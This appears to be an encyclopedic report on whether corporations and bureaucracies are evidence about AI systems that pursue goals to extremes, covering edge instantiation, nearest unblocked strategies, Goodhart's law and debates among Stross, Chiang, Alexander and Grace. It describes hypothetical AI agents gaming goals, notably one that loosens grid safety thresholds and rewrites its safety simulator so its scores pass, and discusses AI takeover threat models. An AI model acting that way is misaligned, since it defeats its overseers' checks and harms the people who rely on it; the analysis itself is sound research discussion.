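# Corporations and bureaucracies as evidence about AI systems that pursue goals to extremes

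## Extreme solutions, loopholes and why firms are a test case

Corporations and government agencies pursue goals with far more money, staff and information than any one person has. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite their record as evidence about superintelligence, a still-theoretical machine that would far outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task. One argument for expecting catastrophe from such a machine is that it is hard to write down everything people care about, so a powerful machine given an imperfect goal will find an extreme solution its makers never wanted and, if they forbid that one, will find another. Firms and agencies have long pursued imperfect goals, so their history looks like a test of this argument, but people disagree about the result. Some think corporations are already runaway machines of this kind. Others think humanity's long coexistence with them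 counts against the argument, and a further group replies that AI would lack whatever restrains a company.

In this report, an optimizer is any person, organization or machine that searches for the options that score highest on some goal.

### The cauldron

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, named the first half of the argument in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article he last edited in 2016. The term means that the solution that scores highest on a stated goal tends to be a strange extreme that defeats the goal's purpose. He offered this as a hypothesis about advanced machines. He thought the problem was solvable in principle but expected most simple repairs to fail, and he used a story borrowed from the Sorcerer's Apprentice to show why.

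Someone orders an artificial agent to fill a cauldron with water, expecting it to stop after about four buckets, but the agent floods the workplace. In the simplest version of the story, the designer gave the agent a utility function (a rule that assigns a score to every outcome) that rises with the amount of water touching the cauldron's inside. Under that rule, 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The agent is pursuing the highest possible score, without malice or misunderstanding.

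The designer now forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build helper machines. The helpers, which the limit does not cover, build more helpers, and the workplace floods again.

A more careful designer might set the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 if it doesn't, so that extra water doesn't raise the score. But a score of 1 isn't guaranteed, because a part might fail or somebody might drain the cauldron. If filling it the ordinary way succeeds with probability 99.9%, and building a crowd of helpers to refill it repeatedly raises that to 99.99%, an agent that maximizes its expected score will build the helpers.

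The same point has a short algebraic form. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a factory AI whose designers want exactly 15 widgets and penalize the square of any miss. If v is the number of widgets, the expected score is

E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Ordinary competent work minimizes the last term, because it brings average output to 15. The variance is harder to minimize. Random events keep disturbing production, and the AI can nearly always reduce their effect a little further by adding spare capacity, taking over its suppliers, or eventually removing people who might get in the way. An AI with a modest target can therefore still go to unusual extremes to reduce uncertainty.

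Yudkowsky considered another fix, an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. His case is weaker here, because the rule permits pouring in four buckets as well as flooding the room, and gives no reason to prefer the flood. He has to assume further that some step in the agent's thinking still ranks plans by a score of its own. His example is a planning routine that happens to favour whichever plan takes up the least disk space. That could happen, but it is a guess about how such machines will work inside.

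### Forbidding one solution at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general form of the 50-kilogram limit's failure (Arbital was a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI). When a strategy is forbidden, a goal-seeker turns to the closest remaining option, which is the nearest unblocked strategy. The article follows an imaginary AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and tidies files. Its programmers add computing power, and it begins planning to give people heroin. They attach a penalty of 100 points to heroin, and after the next upgrade it plans to use cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it proposes to invent a new one. Later it thinks of paying humans to inject the drugs, and then of an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After some of these repairs the AI goes back to harmless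 chores, so they appear to have worked until it becomes able to think of more options.

Arbital lists conditions for this pattern. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, so that options similar to the forbidden one are attractive for the same reason. The setting must also be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square holds because there is no tenth square that works like the centre. Finally, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. In chess they can, because the rules define a win.

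Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that sensible people would never build a system to maximize something minus a list of exceptions, because the design is plainly hopeless. He read the problem as an argument against one way of building AI, but Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also turn out to maximize something. The history of companies can't settle that disagreement, because it is about machines. But the article also appeals to human behaviour. It grants that people obeying the law are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms, then observes that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, people who expect no penalty for following only the letter of the law very often switch to a similar practice that is still legal.

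### Why a maximum pushes other things to extremes

Neither story explains why the highest-scoring outcomes should be so strange. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a goal depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimizes it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

Extreme solutions arise mostly from competition for resources. Time, money and space that serve something outside the goal could serve the goal instead. Moving a little more across raises the score, so the optimizer stops only when there is nothing left to move. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this and illustrated it with a website that recommends content. The site's designers care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content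 diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the model requires the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. The best balance is five of each, for a total of 20. If the system's score counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14. The site begins with plenty of diversity and well-being and little revenue, so the first changes increase total value and the losses come later. In this example, the losses eventually came whichever two attributes the score included.

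The general theorem holds only under two conditions, which matter for the comparison with firms. Improving one thing must at some point make another worse, and at least one of the neglected things must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. If a neglected quantity cannot fall far, a maximizer does limited damage.

Revenue in this example is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people want that is harder to measure. Profit and waiting time can also be proxies. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the popular wording of Goodhart's law, economists' saying about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the article's example, a regulator requires banks to hold reserves of 3% under an exact definition. Accountants then arrange the balance sheet to fit that definition, so the figure becomes a worse guide to whether the bank is sound. The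 article adds that a stronger search finds smaller loopholes, so a measure may fail under a powerful optimizer even if it worked under a weak one.

Optimizing a proxy is not always as harmful as Goodhart's law suggests, however. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with observing that when a proxy and a goal rise together, with bell-curve scatter around the trend, the option with the highest proxy will usually be less good than it looks, but still the best available pick and probably a very good one. The article says nobody has yet stated convincingly when the damaging kind of divergence sets in. Much of the disagreement over corporations is about whether profit diverges from the social good in that damaging way or only scatters around it.

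### What makes a firm an optimizer

A firm meets the argument's conditions. It has a measured goal, usually profit or market value, and resources to pursue it. It employs people, from engineers to tax lawyers, to search for options, and ties their pay and promotion to that measure. A public agency can meet the same conditions, with waiting times or exam results as the measure instead of profit.

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, the economist Michael Jensen (2001) argued that a firm should maximize a single objective, its total market value. His reason was that purposeful behaviour requires a single objective, because nobody can maximize in two dimensions at once. He held that maximizing market value serves society best when there are no monopolies or externalities (costs that an activity puts on people who have no part in the decision). Externalities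 are the economic equivalent of Russell's neglected variables. Jensen was describing what firms should do, and how closely real firms follow his prescription is an empirical question.

Lawyers and economists have also long known that the people in charge can't write the goal down completely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare an AI's reward function to an employment contract. Contracts leave gaps because foreseeing every situation is impossible or too expensive, and because courts can't enforce every term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face the same limits and should plan for a reward that will never fully match what they want. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who calls the problem of aligning AI "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance," where investors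 can write some rules for managers but never all of them.

A firm can also optimize without anyone planning it. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) likens a company's routines to genes because they store what the organization knows and change under selection. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that any competition has to rank its entrants on a single scale, using figures produced in limited time, so the scale is a proxy that leaves out slow consequences. Practices that do well on it then spread as successful organizations grow and others copy them. Braganza cites a model of academic science by Smaldino and McElreath in which no researcher ever changes methods to gain an advantage. Careless methods still take over, because they yield more publications and the scientists who use them train more students. If markets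 work like this, well-meaning directors are weak evidence that a company isn't pursuing its proxy.

### Judging a case

A company that does harm has not thereby confirmed the argument about AI. Firms cause accidents through incompetence, and some executives simply steal. Five questions separate the cases that bear on the argument from those that don't:

1. Did the measured score rise?
2. Did the purpose behind the score fail?
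3. Was the solution far from anything the rule's authors had pictured?
4. When somebody closed the loophole, did another open?
5. Was the harm local, society-wide or catastrophic?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which a power company gives an AI agent charge of the software that runs its grid. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger when a reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The code would now fail the simulations, so the agent rewrites the simulator. Both scores improve while the grid drifts towards a huge blackout. The engineers who chose "fewer outages" as a goal never imagined the agent would achieve it this way. Marklund, Infanger and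 Van Roy say that a designer can nearly always patch a failure once someone has identified it, but they worry about the number of failures nobody has identified.

On the question of scale, Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere under what the agent would achieve by acting at random, which for a complicated task is mostly nothing. This definition captures the idea that the danger comes from competence, since a random agent could hardly get a change to the grid's software accepted, let alone black out a region. But it would count the ruin of one power company as a catastrophe, whereas the argument about superintelligence concerns harm to humanity as a whole. The answer to the first four questions can be yes for a case from business history even if the harm falls far short of that.

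### Two readings of the record

There are two broad explanations for why humanity has survived its corporations so far. The first is that firms would go to extremes if outside checks, such as law, rivals, the press and public opinion, didn't stop them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show mathematically how such checks could work. In their model, a human revises the proxy at regular intervals, and under certain conditions the optimizer then produces steady gains where a fixed goal would have led to ruin. The conditions are that the optimizer doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. A company breaks these conditions if it changes things faster than its regulators can respond, or lobbies them to leave the rules alone.

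The other reading holds that real-world optimization is inherently limited, because searches are shallow and organizations run out of clever options long before they exhaust what is possible. Marklund and colleagues offer some support for this too. They note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes have been benign, and they prove that even a very crude proxy can do some good if the optimizer stays close enough to ordinary behaviour. In their model, though, the limit comes from the optimizer's capability, and under the conditions they set out, a capable enough optimizer causes catastrophe. The claim that optimizers stay moderate at every level of capability therefore needs a further argument.

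The readings predict different things about times and places where outside checks were weak. If outside checks are what prevent extreme solutions, weakening them should lead to solutions like the flooded workplace, with a new one after each attempt to fix the last. If optimization is inherently limited, weakening the checks should lead to more of the ordinary vices, such as overcharging and neglect, and little that would have astonished the people who set the goal.

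Historical cases of firms operating without outside checks, such as the law and the press, are hard to interpret. Those checks tend to be weak during wars or under collapsing governments, so terrible conduct there may owe little to the pursuit of a score. Moderate conduct could also have more than one explanation, since the firm might have been unable to find more extreme options, or its employees might have refused to pursue them. In Braganza's simulation, people who cared about the real goal could hold back a competitive pressure that would otherwise have pushed everyone into chasing the proxy alone.

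## The view that corporations are already runaway optimizers

Some writers think corporations, or the markets that drive them, already behave much like runaway optimizers, and that governments have failed to stop them. Two science fiction authors made the best-known versions of this case at the end of 2017. Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk to a computing congress in Leipzig, described corporations as slow AI, artificial goal-seekers made of people and rules. He was halfway through writing it when he came across a similar essay on BuzzFeed, Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which argued that technology executives who fear superintelligence are picturing their own kind of capitalism.

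People draw three conclusions from the comparison, often without separating them: that corporations are a present danger, that they are a useful model for AI, and that worry about superintelligent AI is misplaced. Each needs its own support. For example, corporations could be doing great harm now without that making superintelligent AI any safer.

### An agent made of people

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, explained how a corporation could count as an artificial agent. He started from a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A corporation keeps its knowledge in databases, memos and its employees' minds. It makes decisions through procedures that check individuals'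 proposals against the organization's priorities.

This concept is broad enough that Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies it to nations and thermostats. Kuipers makes the more interesting claim that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. He reasons that Apple couldn't have fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 if the two had been the same agent. A tiny company, on the other hand, does whatever its owner wants.

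The firing could also have been office politics, in which one group of managers beat another. Kuipers grants this, but says the politics may be how a corporation makes decisions, much as a brain settles on an action when some neurons excite a response and others suppress it. The example shows that no single person controlled Apple, but not that Apple had a goal of its own beyond what the winning managers wanted.

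Stross treated companies as a form of AI and dated its invention to some time between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let anyone register a company as a separate legal person for a fee. He compared employees to the cells of a body, because a company can replace any of them, even a chief executive who damages the business, and carry on.

### What corporations maximize

Elon Musk had warned about the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that ends up turning all the metal in the solar system into them. Stross replied that Musk was already running three such maximizers, with Tesla maximizing batteries, SpaceX payloads in orbit, and Solar City solar panels. He saw a common aim behind all three, "to generate revenue". A company that makes no money goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one, so it has to pursue money whatever its founders cared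 about. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means.

Stross is imprecise, though, about what corporations maximize. He speaks of revenue in one place and shareholders' returns in another, and one can rise without the other. In his own example, Uber subsidized its drivers to put rival firms out of business, sacrificing profit for growth. The argument from survival is also weaker than he needs, because it shows only that a company must make enough money to stay in business. A company that does so may have some freedom in what it does next.

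He partly concedes the point, saying that real corporations have "multiple agendas", which are their product, profit, expansion, and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Having several goals makes them unlike the simple paperclip machine, but it doesn't necessarily make them safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation website also had more than one goal, and it still ruined the things its score left out.

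Stross's evidence is mixed. He says the car industry alone isn't a pure maximizer, but that together with oil, road building and insurance it forms a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year in crashes. However, crashes are a foreseeable side effect of something people wanted, and it took no clever search to produce them. Stross also credits regulation with making cars much safer, through seat belts and crumple zones.

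His examples of failed regulation are closer to the argument about AI. Companies lobby for favourable rules, and regulators who need expertise recruit from the industries they oversee. Other rules arrive too late. In 2011 European websites had to start warning visitors about cookies, small files that can track people from site to site. Regulators had aimed at one tracking method out of several, and companies had others that used no cookies. This resembles a nearest unblocked strategy, except that companies were already using the alternatives before the rule existed.

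Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, sees the runaway machine in financial markets instead. He makes the case in *Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of his 2017 book *WTF?* named after the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He regards the market as a hybrid AI, part human and part algorithm, and asks what its "fitness function" is, meaning the measure by which it selects what survives. After the Second World War, he writes, Western governments aimed for full employment. When inflation soared in the 1970s, they made low inflation the target, and over the following decade companies settled on the share price.

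O'Reilly traces that last change through a few well-meaning people. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a business's social responsibility is to increase its profits. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling wrote about managers who look after themselves at the owners' expense, which others took as a reason to pay managers in shares. O'Reilly dates the machine's takeover from a 1981 speech in which Jack Welch announced that General Electric would sell or close any business that wasn't first or second in its market and growing faster than that market.

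His best evidence concerns share buybacks. When a company buys its own shares, fewer remain, so earnings per share go up even if the company earns no more. He cites the economist William Lazonick's finding that Fortune 500 companies spent $3.4 trillion on buybacks between 2004 and 2013, or 51% of their profits. They paid out another 35% as dividends, which left 14% to reinvest. Buybacks raise a proxy without improving what it measures, though some of that money presumably went to investors who found better uses for it.

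The chapter also gives an example in which closing one loophole led companies to use another. A 1993 American law limited the ordinary income that companies could pay top managers. The managers whose pay was at stake looked for a way around the limit, and companies shifted more of that pay into stock. Accounting rules at first made this easier, because a company had to disclose the options it gave its managers but didn't have to count their value as a cost.

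But O'Reilly's chapter also contains counterexamples. The outdoor retailer REI belongs to its customers and has grown faster than its publicly traded competitors. Vanguard, which belongs to the funds it manages, became the second-largest asset manager in the United States by keeping fees low. If the market eliminated every firm that put something ahead of outside shareholders, neither should have done so well. O'Reilly takes their success as a sign that people can redesign the system, but it also suggests that the system controls companies less than the *Terminator* comparison implies.

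Mike Loukides (2019) summarized the complaint in *Maximizing paper clips*, written for O'Reilly's company. He argued that the real danger comes when economic systems work properly, because "they're maximizing the wrong function".

In a Financial Times interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, Russell suggested thinking of fossil fuel companies as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximizing profit. "It is a machine that has human components but functions as a machine," he said, and he thought it had outwitted the rest of the human race. Of all the examples, this one comes nearest in scale to the argument about superintelligence, and it has the right structure, since the climate doesn't appear in the companies' accounts. But it may give the companies too much credit, because billions of customers wanted cheap fuel, and an industry can succeed by selling it to them without outwitting anybody.

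### Insight

Chiang was less interested in what corporations maximize than in their failure to question what they are doing. He began with another of Musk's examples, an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth's surface with strawberry fields. He used to find it odd that such machines could solve problems no human could, yet never stepped back, as nearly every adult has, to ask whether their current plan was a good idea. He calls this ability insight. Then he realized that people already live among "machines that demonstrate a complete lack of insight, we just call them corporations".

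Chiang acknowledged that corporations are run by humans, who are presumably capable of insight. But he complained that under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it, and learn to replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides". For instance, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang saw the same attitude in the imagined superintelligence, which considers only who is going to stop it. He found it ironic that technologists wanted to give AI good values when society had never managed to give them to Facebook or Amazon.

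Kuipers had similarly doubted that a corporation could feel shame or guilt, the feelings that make social pressure work on people. He hoped companies might learn to draw on the conscience of their staff. He argued that the law allows this, because directors may consider workers, customers and the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interest. Chiang's remedy was also mild. He wanted companies to reconsider how they practise capitalism, but didn't ask them to give it up.

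### From corporations to computers

Stross wanted to use the history of corporations to work out what computer AI would do. He expected "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension", used by companies and others with their own goals. He dismissed the idea of a runaway intelligence as religion in disguise, and he didn't expect a human-like, self-directed AI any time soon.

Stross's forecast starts from the decision, in about 1995, to pay for the web with advertising. Advertisers want attention, but people have only 168 hours in a week and ignore most of what they see on screen. Some advertisements also reach people who will never buy the product, as when Stross, who keeps cats, sees one for dog biscuits. To earn more from the same hours, the industry had to find out who people were and what would hold their attention, so it built systems to track them and show them whatever they reacted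 to, including things that frightened or angered them. The industry's goal and the shortage of attention led to a surveillance system without anybody having to want one at the start.

From there he predicted propaganda aimed at individual voters, convincing fake video, apps tuned by software to be addictive, and an app that would direct a mob to its victims. He thought these would warp societies "even worse than the old slow AIs of yore have done". The law already struggled with corporations, and he expected it to do worse with machines that change faster than courts can act. The mob app is his weakest example because, as one of his readers objected, somebody would have to want the violence, and the problem would then be an ordinary human motive with a new tool.

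Stross believed that corporations were dangerous and that AI would make things worse. But *Four short links* (2018), a list of recommended reading from O'Reilly's company, summarized his talk as saying "don't worry about AI" because corporations were already runaway entities with a single goal. The summary was also wrong about the single goal, which Stross had denied.

O'Reilly's own position is less clear. His chapter ends by urging people to control today's hybrid machine, not "some fabled future artificial superintelligence". But in *What'd I miss?*, his look back at 2017, he wrote that what people should fear about AI is its relentless pursuit of their ill-considered wishes. He illustrated this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the tale from which Yudkowsky took his cauldron example. He seems to accept that machines can pursue goals this way and to think that the most urgent case is financial.

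Kuipers called the risk of robots taking over "very small" but gave little reason for it. He came closest to a reason when he remarked that competition gives corporations a drive to survive, which a robot may or may not have. In his more pessimistic passages, he suggested that corporations might subjugate humans, as farming does chickens and dairy cows, rather than drive them extinct. He also imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders, in which case a warning about corporations would also be a warning about AI.

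Russell drew the opposite lesson from the same comparison. He cites the fossil fuel industry as a warning about what a fixed objective does. In *If We Succeed* he wrote that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. He also turned a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* into a magazine article titled *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. His remedy is a machine that is unsure what people want and keeps checking with them.

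Loukides argued more modestly that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from the planet's present troubles, and that those who bring corporations under control will develop the tools to manage future machines. This advice about priorities could be sound even if superintelligence is dangerous. But it assumes that the tools would also work on AI, and Stross, whom Loukides cites in support, had said that the law would work even less well on fast-changing AI than on companies.

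### Scott Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted much of the comparison. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, politics for getting elected and capitalism for money, so he expected future AIs to resemble all of them in some respects. He wrote that Facebook's employees know people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand what humans value and not care.

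Chiang thought it strange that a brilliant machine would never have the insight to reconsider its goal, yet he described organizations full of intelligent people that don't reconsider theirs. If he was right about corporations, the strawberry machine is more plausible.

Alexander objected to treating the likeness between corporations and AI systems as reassurance about AI. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but it would be absurd to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build one on Earth. The example works because stars and fusion plants share a mechanism. Stars are evidence that fusion can happen, so they slightly support the view that a fusion plant can be built.

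Alexander was just as doubtful of Chiang's claim that Silicon Valley was projecting, or seeing its own faults in others. He argued that people can find such resemblances anywhere. He joked that physicists came to imagine black holes, which suck in everything around them, because Einstein's fame had drawn money from the humanities into physics. He had also seen careless therapists treat a patient who feared that her husband hated their children. They told her the hatred was really her own, then learned that the husband was abusing the children. Alexander added that the theory came from Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, rather than from Silicon Valley, and that technology executives took it up later.

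Several of his readers thought he had misunderstood what Chiang was criticizing. One, komponisto, took Chiang to be arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. Komponisto noted that this could be an argument for the safety of AI only if capitalism were safe, and Chiang thought capitalism was dangerous. Another reader suggested worrying about both capitalism and AI.

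The readers were right about most of the essay, including its closing appeal to companies. But Chiang did make the other claim that Alexander attributed to him. He wrote that the fears of superintelligence were probably genuine, but added, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He gave two loose reasons. The first concerned the machines of 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which had just taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level, didn't worry him because its methods were no use in the physical world, and a robot that could cook scrambled eggs was still far off. The second was that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine it as a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems.

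A commenter on Slate Star Codex replied that if a superintelligence might take any of a billion forms, nobody has grounds for thinking most of them are safe. Another pointed out that an AI mathematician that cared only about theorems might want the atoms in human bodies to build itself a larger brain. The second reply assumes an AI that maximizes its goal without limit, which is the point in dispute, but the first shows that being vague about what form a superintelligence would take is no reason to think it safe.

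Chiang later challenged the theory more directly. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he examined the idea that AI programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end, and found it less plausible the more closely he looked at its assumptions. An argument like that could show that the worry is misplaced, and it doesn't depend on corporations.

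### Which conclusions hold up

Alexander's reply does not address the claim that corporations are a present danger. That claim depends on what corporations have done, and a company can do great damage without being a runaway optimizer. Some of his commenters asked why anyone would single out corporations, since badly chosen incentives cause trouble in every economic system. Kuipers could have answered that his warning applies to large organizations generally, because he counted governments, unions and churches as the same kind of entity.

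Corporations are a useful but limited model for AI. They show that an organization can keep doing harm even when its members collectively know enough to recognize the harm and none of them wants it. They can't show how far a more capable machine would go, because firms are far less capable than a superintelligence would be. Stross's forecast about advertising is probably the best use of the model, because it predicts a checkable result from a specific goal and a specific shortage.

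The comparison with corporations does not support the conclusion that worry about AI is misplaced. If people have already built powerful goal-seekers and lost control of them, there is little reason to expect better luck with the next kind. One of Alexander's readers noted that the most likely builders of a dangerous AI are companies pursuing money, so anyone who fears such an AI has a reason to care about those companies too. The corporate record would be reassuring only if corporations had been fairly harmless, and Stross and Chiang thought they were far from it.

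## The view that the corporate record counts against AI catastrophe

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the resemblance between corporations and dangerous AI in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). It lists many gaps in the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Grace reasons that if the argument fits corporations as well as it fits AI, and corporations haven't ended the world, then something may be wrong with the argument. Philosophers call this a parity argument, because it applies the same reasoning to a familiar case where the conclusion seems false.

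### From AI to corporations

Grace first set out the case for AI catastrophe in three steps.

1. Any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed. People will pay for a system that can take an objective and work out for itself how to reach it, and training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it. A system with some goals may also make itself more consistent in pursuing them.
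2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody can write down what humans want, and systems with almost any other goal have a reason to take control of resources. Bad goals can also be useful at first. An AI told to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to harm society openly. And even if somebody found a good goal, nobody knows a reliable way to give it to an AI.
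3. A set of such systems could take control of the future from humans, either quickly, through new technology or runaway self-improvement, or gradually, by gathering power and resources.

Grace then replaced "AI" with "corporation" in the argument. In this version, companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody has found a corporate goal that captures everything people care about, and maximizing revenue is useful in the short term, whatever its later effects. A corporation also has far more thinking power than a person. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she added that even when an individual is very good at something, a company can find and use the best person on its staff. The same three steps imply that corporations are about to take over the world.

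The substitution is rough. Grace left in some sentences about machine learning that make no sense in the corporate version, and remarked that a couple of pieces didn't carry over but didn't seem essential. People who worry mainly about the training process would disagree. They fear that training will give an AI goals its makers did not choose and cannot detect, and the corporate version has nothing quite like that. The nearest equivalent is the agency problem, in which managers serve themselves at the owners' expense, but owners at least know roughly what managers are likely to want.

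Grace accepted that the argument "does point at real issues with corporations", but said that people don't generally consider those issues existentially deadly. She offered the present world as a picture of how things might go with AI. It contains large, powerful systems whose goals nobody fully understands. Those goals aren't human goals, but they overlap enough that many people are glad the systems exist. The systems seek power and cause problems, which people and other organizations keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

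Grace anticipated the obvious defence that perhaps corporations haven't destroyed the world because the humans inside them can rein them in, because they aren't smart enough, or because they aren't coherent enough to pursue one goal consistently. She didn't dispute any of this, but replied that the argument about AI then has to include these conditions, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. The argument as she had laid it out was about powerful goal-directed systems in general.

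One of her readers thought this unfair, since she had written the outline herself and other people had discussed the differences at length. The complaint has some force, because the outline was only a summary. But two years later Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, and they still listed corporations as an unanswered objection. They intended this version as a strong form of the argument. Its first step was more cautious, requiring only that some superhuman systems have goals. They also added that competition between AI systems might favour unsafe ones, because safer systems may not be cheaper or more profitable, and this makes the argument fit corporations better than before.

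### Which step fails

If the same reasoning applies to corporations and AI, and corporations aren't about to end the world, then either at least one of the three steps is false for corporations or the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The matching step could still be true of AI. For example, corporations might be harmless only because they are weak, which a superintelligence wouldn't be. The comparison therefore can't show that AI is safe, but it does show that the reasons given for the three steps are inadequate, because the same reasons would have led someone in 1900 to a false prediction about companies.

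The steps are also only probable. Someone who gives each of the three an 80% chance, taking the earlier ones as given, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 51%. That person would not be very surprised that corporations had left the world intact. The many thousands of companies don't count as many thousands of tests, because the third step is about what a whole population of them would do together. The corporate record is therefore evidence mainly against being nearly certain of disaster. Grace similarly concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely. In the interview she put the chance of the world being destroyed at roughly 19%, partly by calculation and partly by guesswork, and said she might since have gone higher.

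The "weak version" of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, as defined in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. No corporation has pursued any goal to that extreme, so corporate history can't refute this version of the argument. It can only be evidence about a quantitative version, which concerns how much optimization it takes before things go badly. Someone could accept the weak version and still think that companies are far below the dangerous amount, and that AI systems will be for a long time.

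Grace's other objections suggest where the corporate version of the argument might fail. First, companies may not be goal-directed in the required sense. She distinguishes a true maximizer from a "weak pseudo-agent", which tends to bring something about without searching for every new way to do it. She imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable much as a person with that job would. They make plans and forecast the market, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed them to behave that way. She thinks buyers might prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

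Another possibility is that corporate goals are bad only in a limited way. Society can live with fairly nasty people because doing something terrible is seldom in their interest, and the same incentives work on companies. Grace thinks incentives could also restrain some imperfect AI systems, though probably a narrower range of them as the systems became more capable.

The last argument is that taking over the world is a poor way to achieve most goals. Grace wrote that she would like some good romance and that controlling the universe would probably help, but that the plan is still laughable because it would be so hard to carry out. In her example about Amazon, AI systems try to maximize the company's market share within broadly legal limits. People buy huge amounts of stuff and wonder whether it is too much, but murdering everyone is never the best strategy. Takeover would presumably be easier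 for a superintelligence than for Grace, so the argument depends on how much easier.

If companies are safe because they behave like people doing a job, AI that imitates people may be safe too, even if it is very capable. But if companies are safe because they are unable to take over, more capable AI might not be safe.

The undated forum post *Companies as proto-ASI* instead uses companies as a reason to worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its author wanted an argument that would persuade relatives at Christmas dinner, and offered each large company as proof that a system can be smarter than any individual, consist mostly of well-meaning people, and still not serve human well-being. The examples include Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and tobacco companies' denials that smoking was harmful.

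This is good evidence for part of the second step: powerful systems do end up with goals that differ from most people's, so people will probably get an AI's goals somewhat wrong too. But the step also requires outcomes as bad as an empty universe, and a rigged emissions test is far less harmful. Corporate history doesn't support the claim that somewhat wrong goals are deadly, at least in systems no more powerful than companies have been.

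### What a repaired argument would have to prove

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

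Thorstad's distinction fits corporations well, though he wasn't writing about them. Money and influence are useful to nearly every company, and nearly every company pursues them, but none has done so to the point of disempowering everyone. The argument for AI catastrophe depends on the claim that powerful agents would go that far. Companies are a large class of powerful agents, and the claim isn't clearly true of them.

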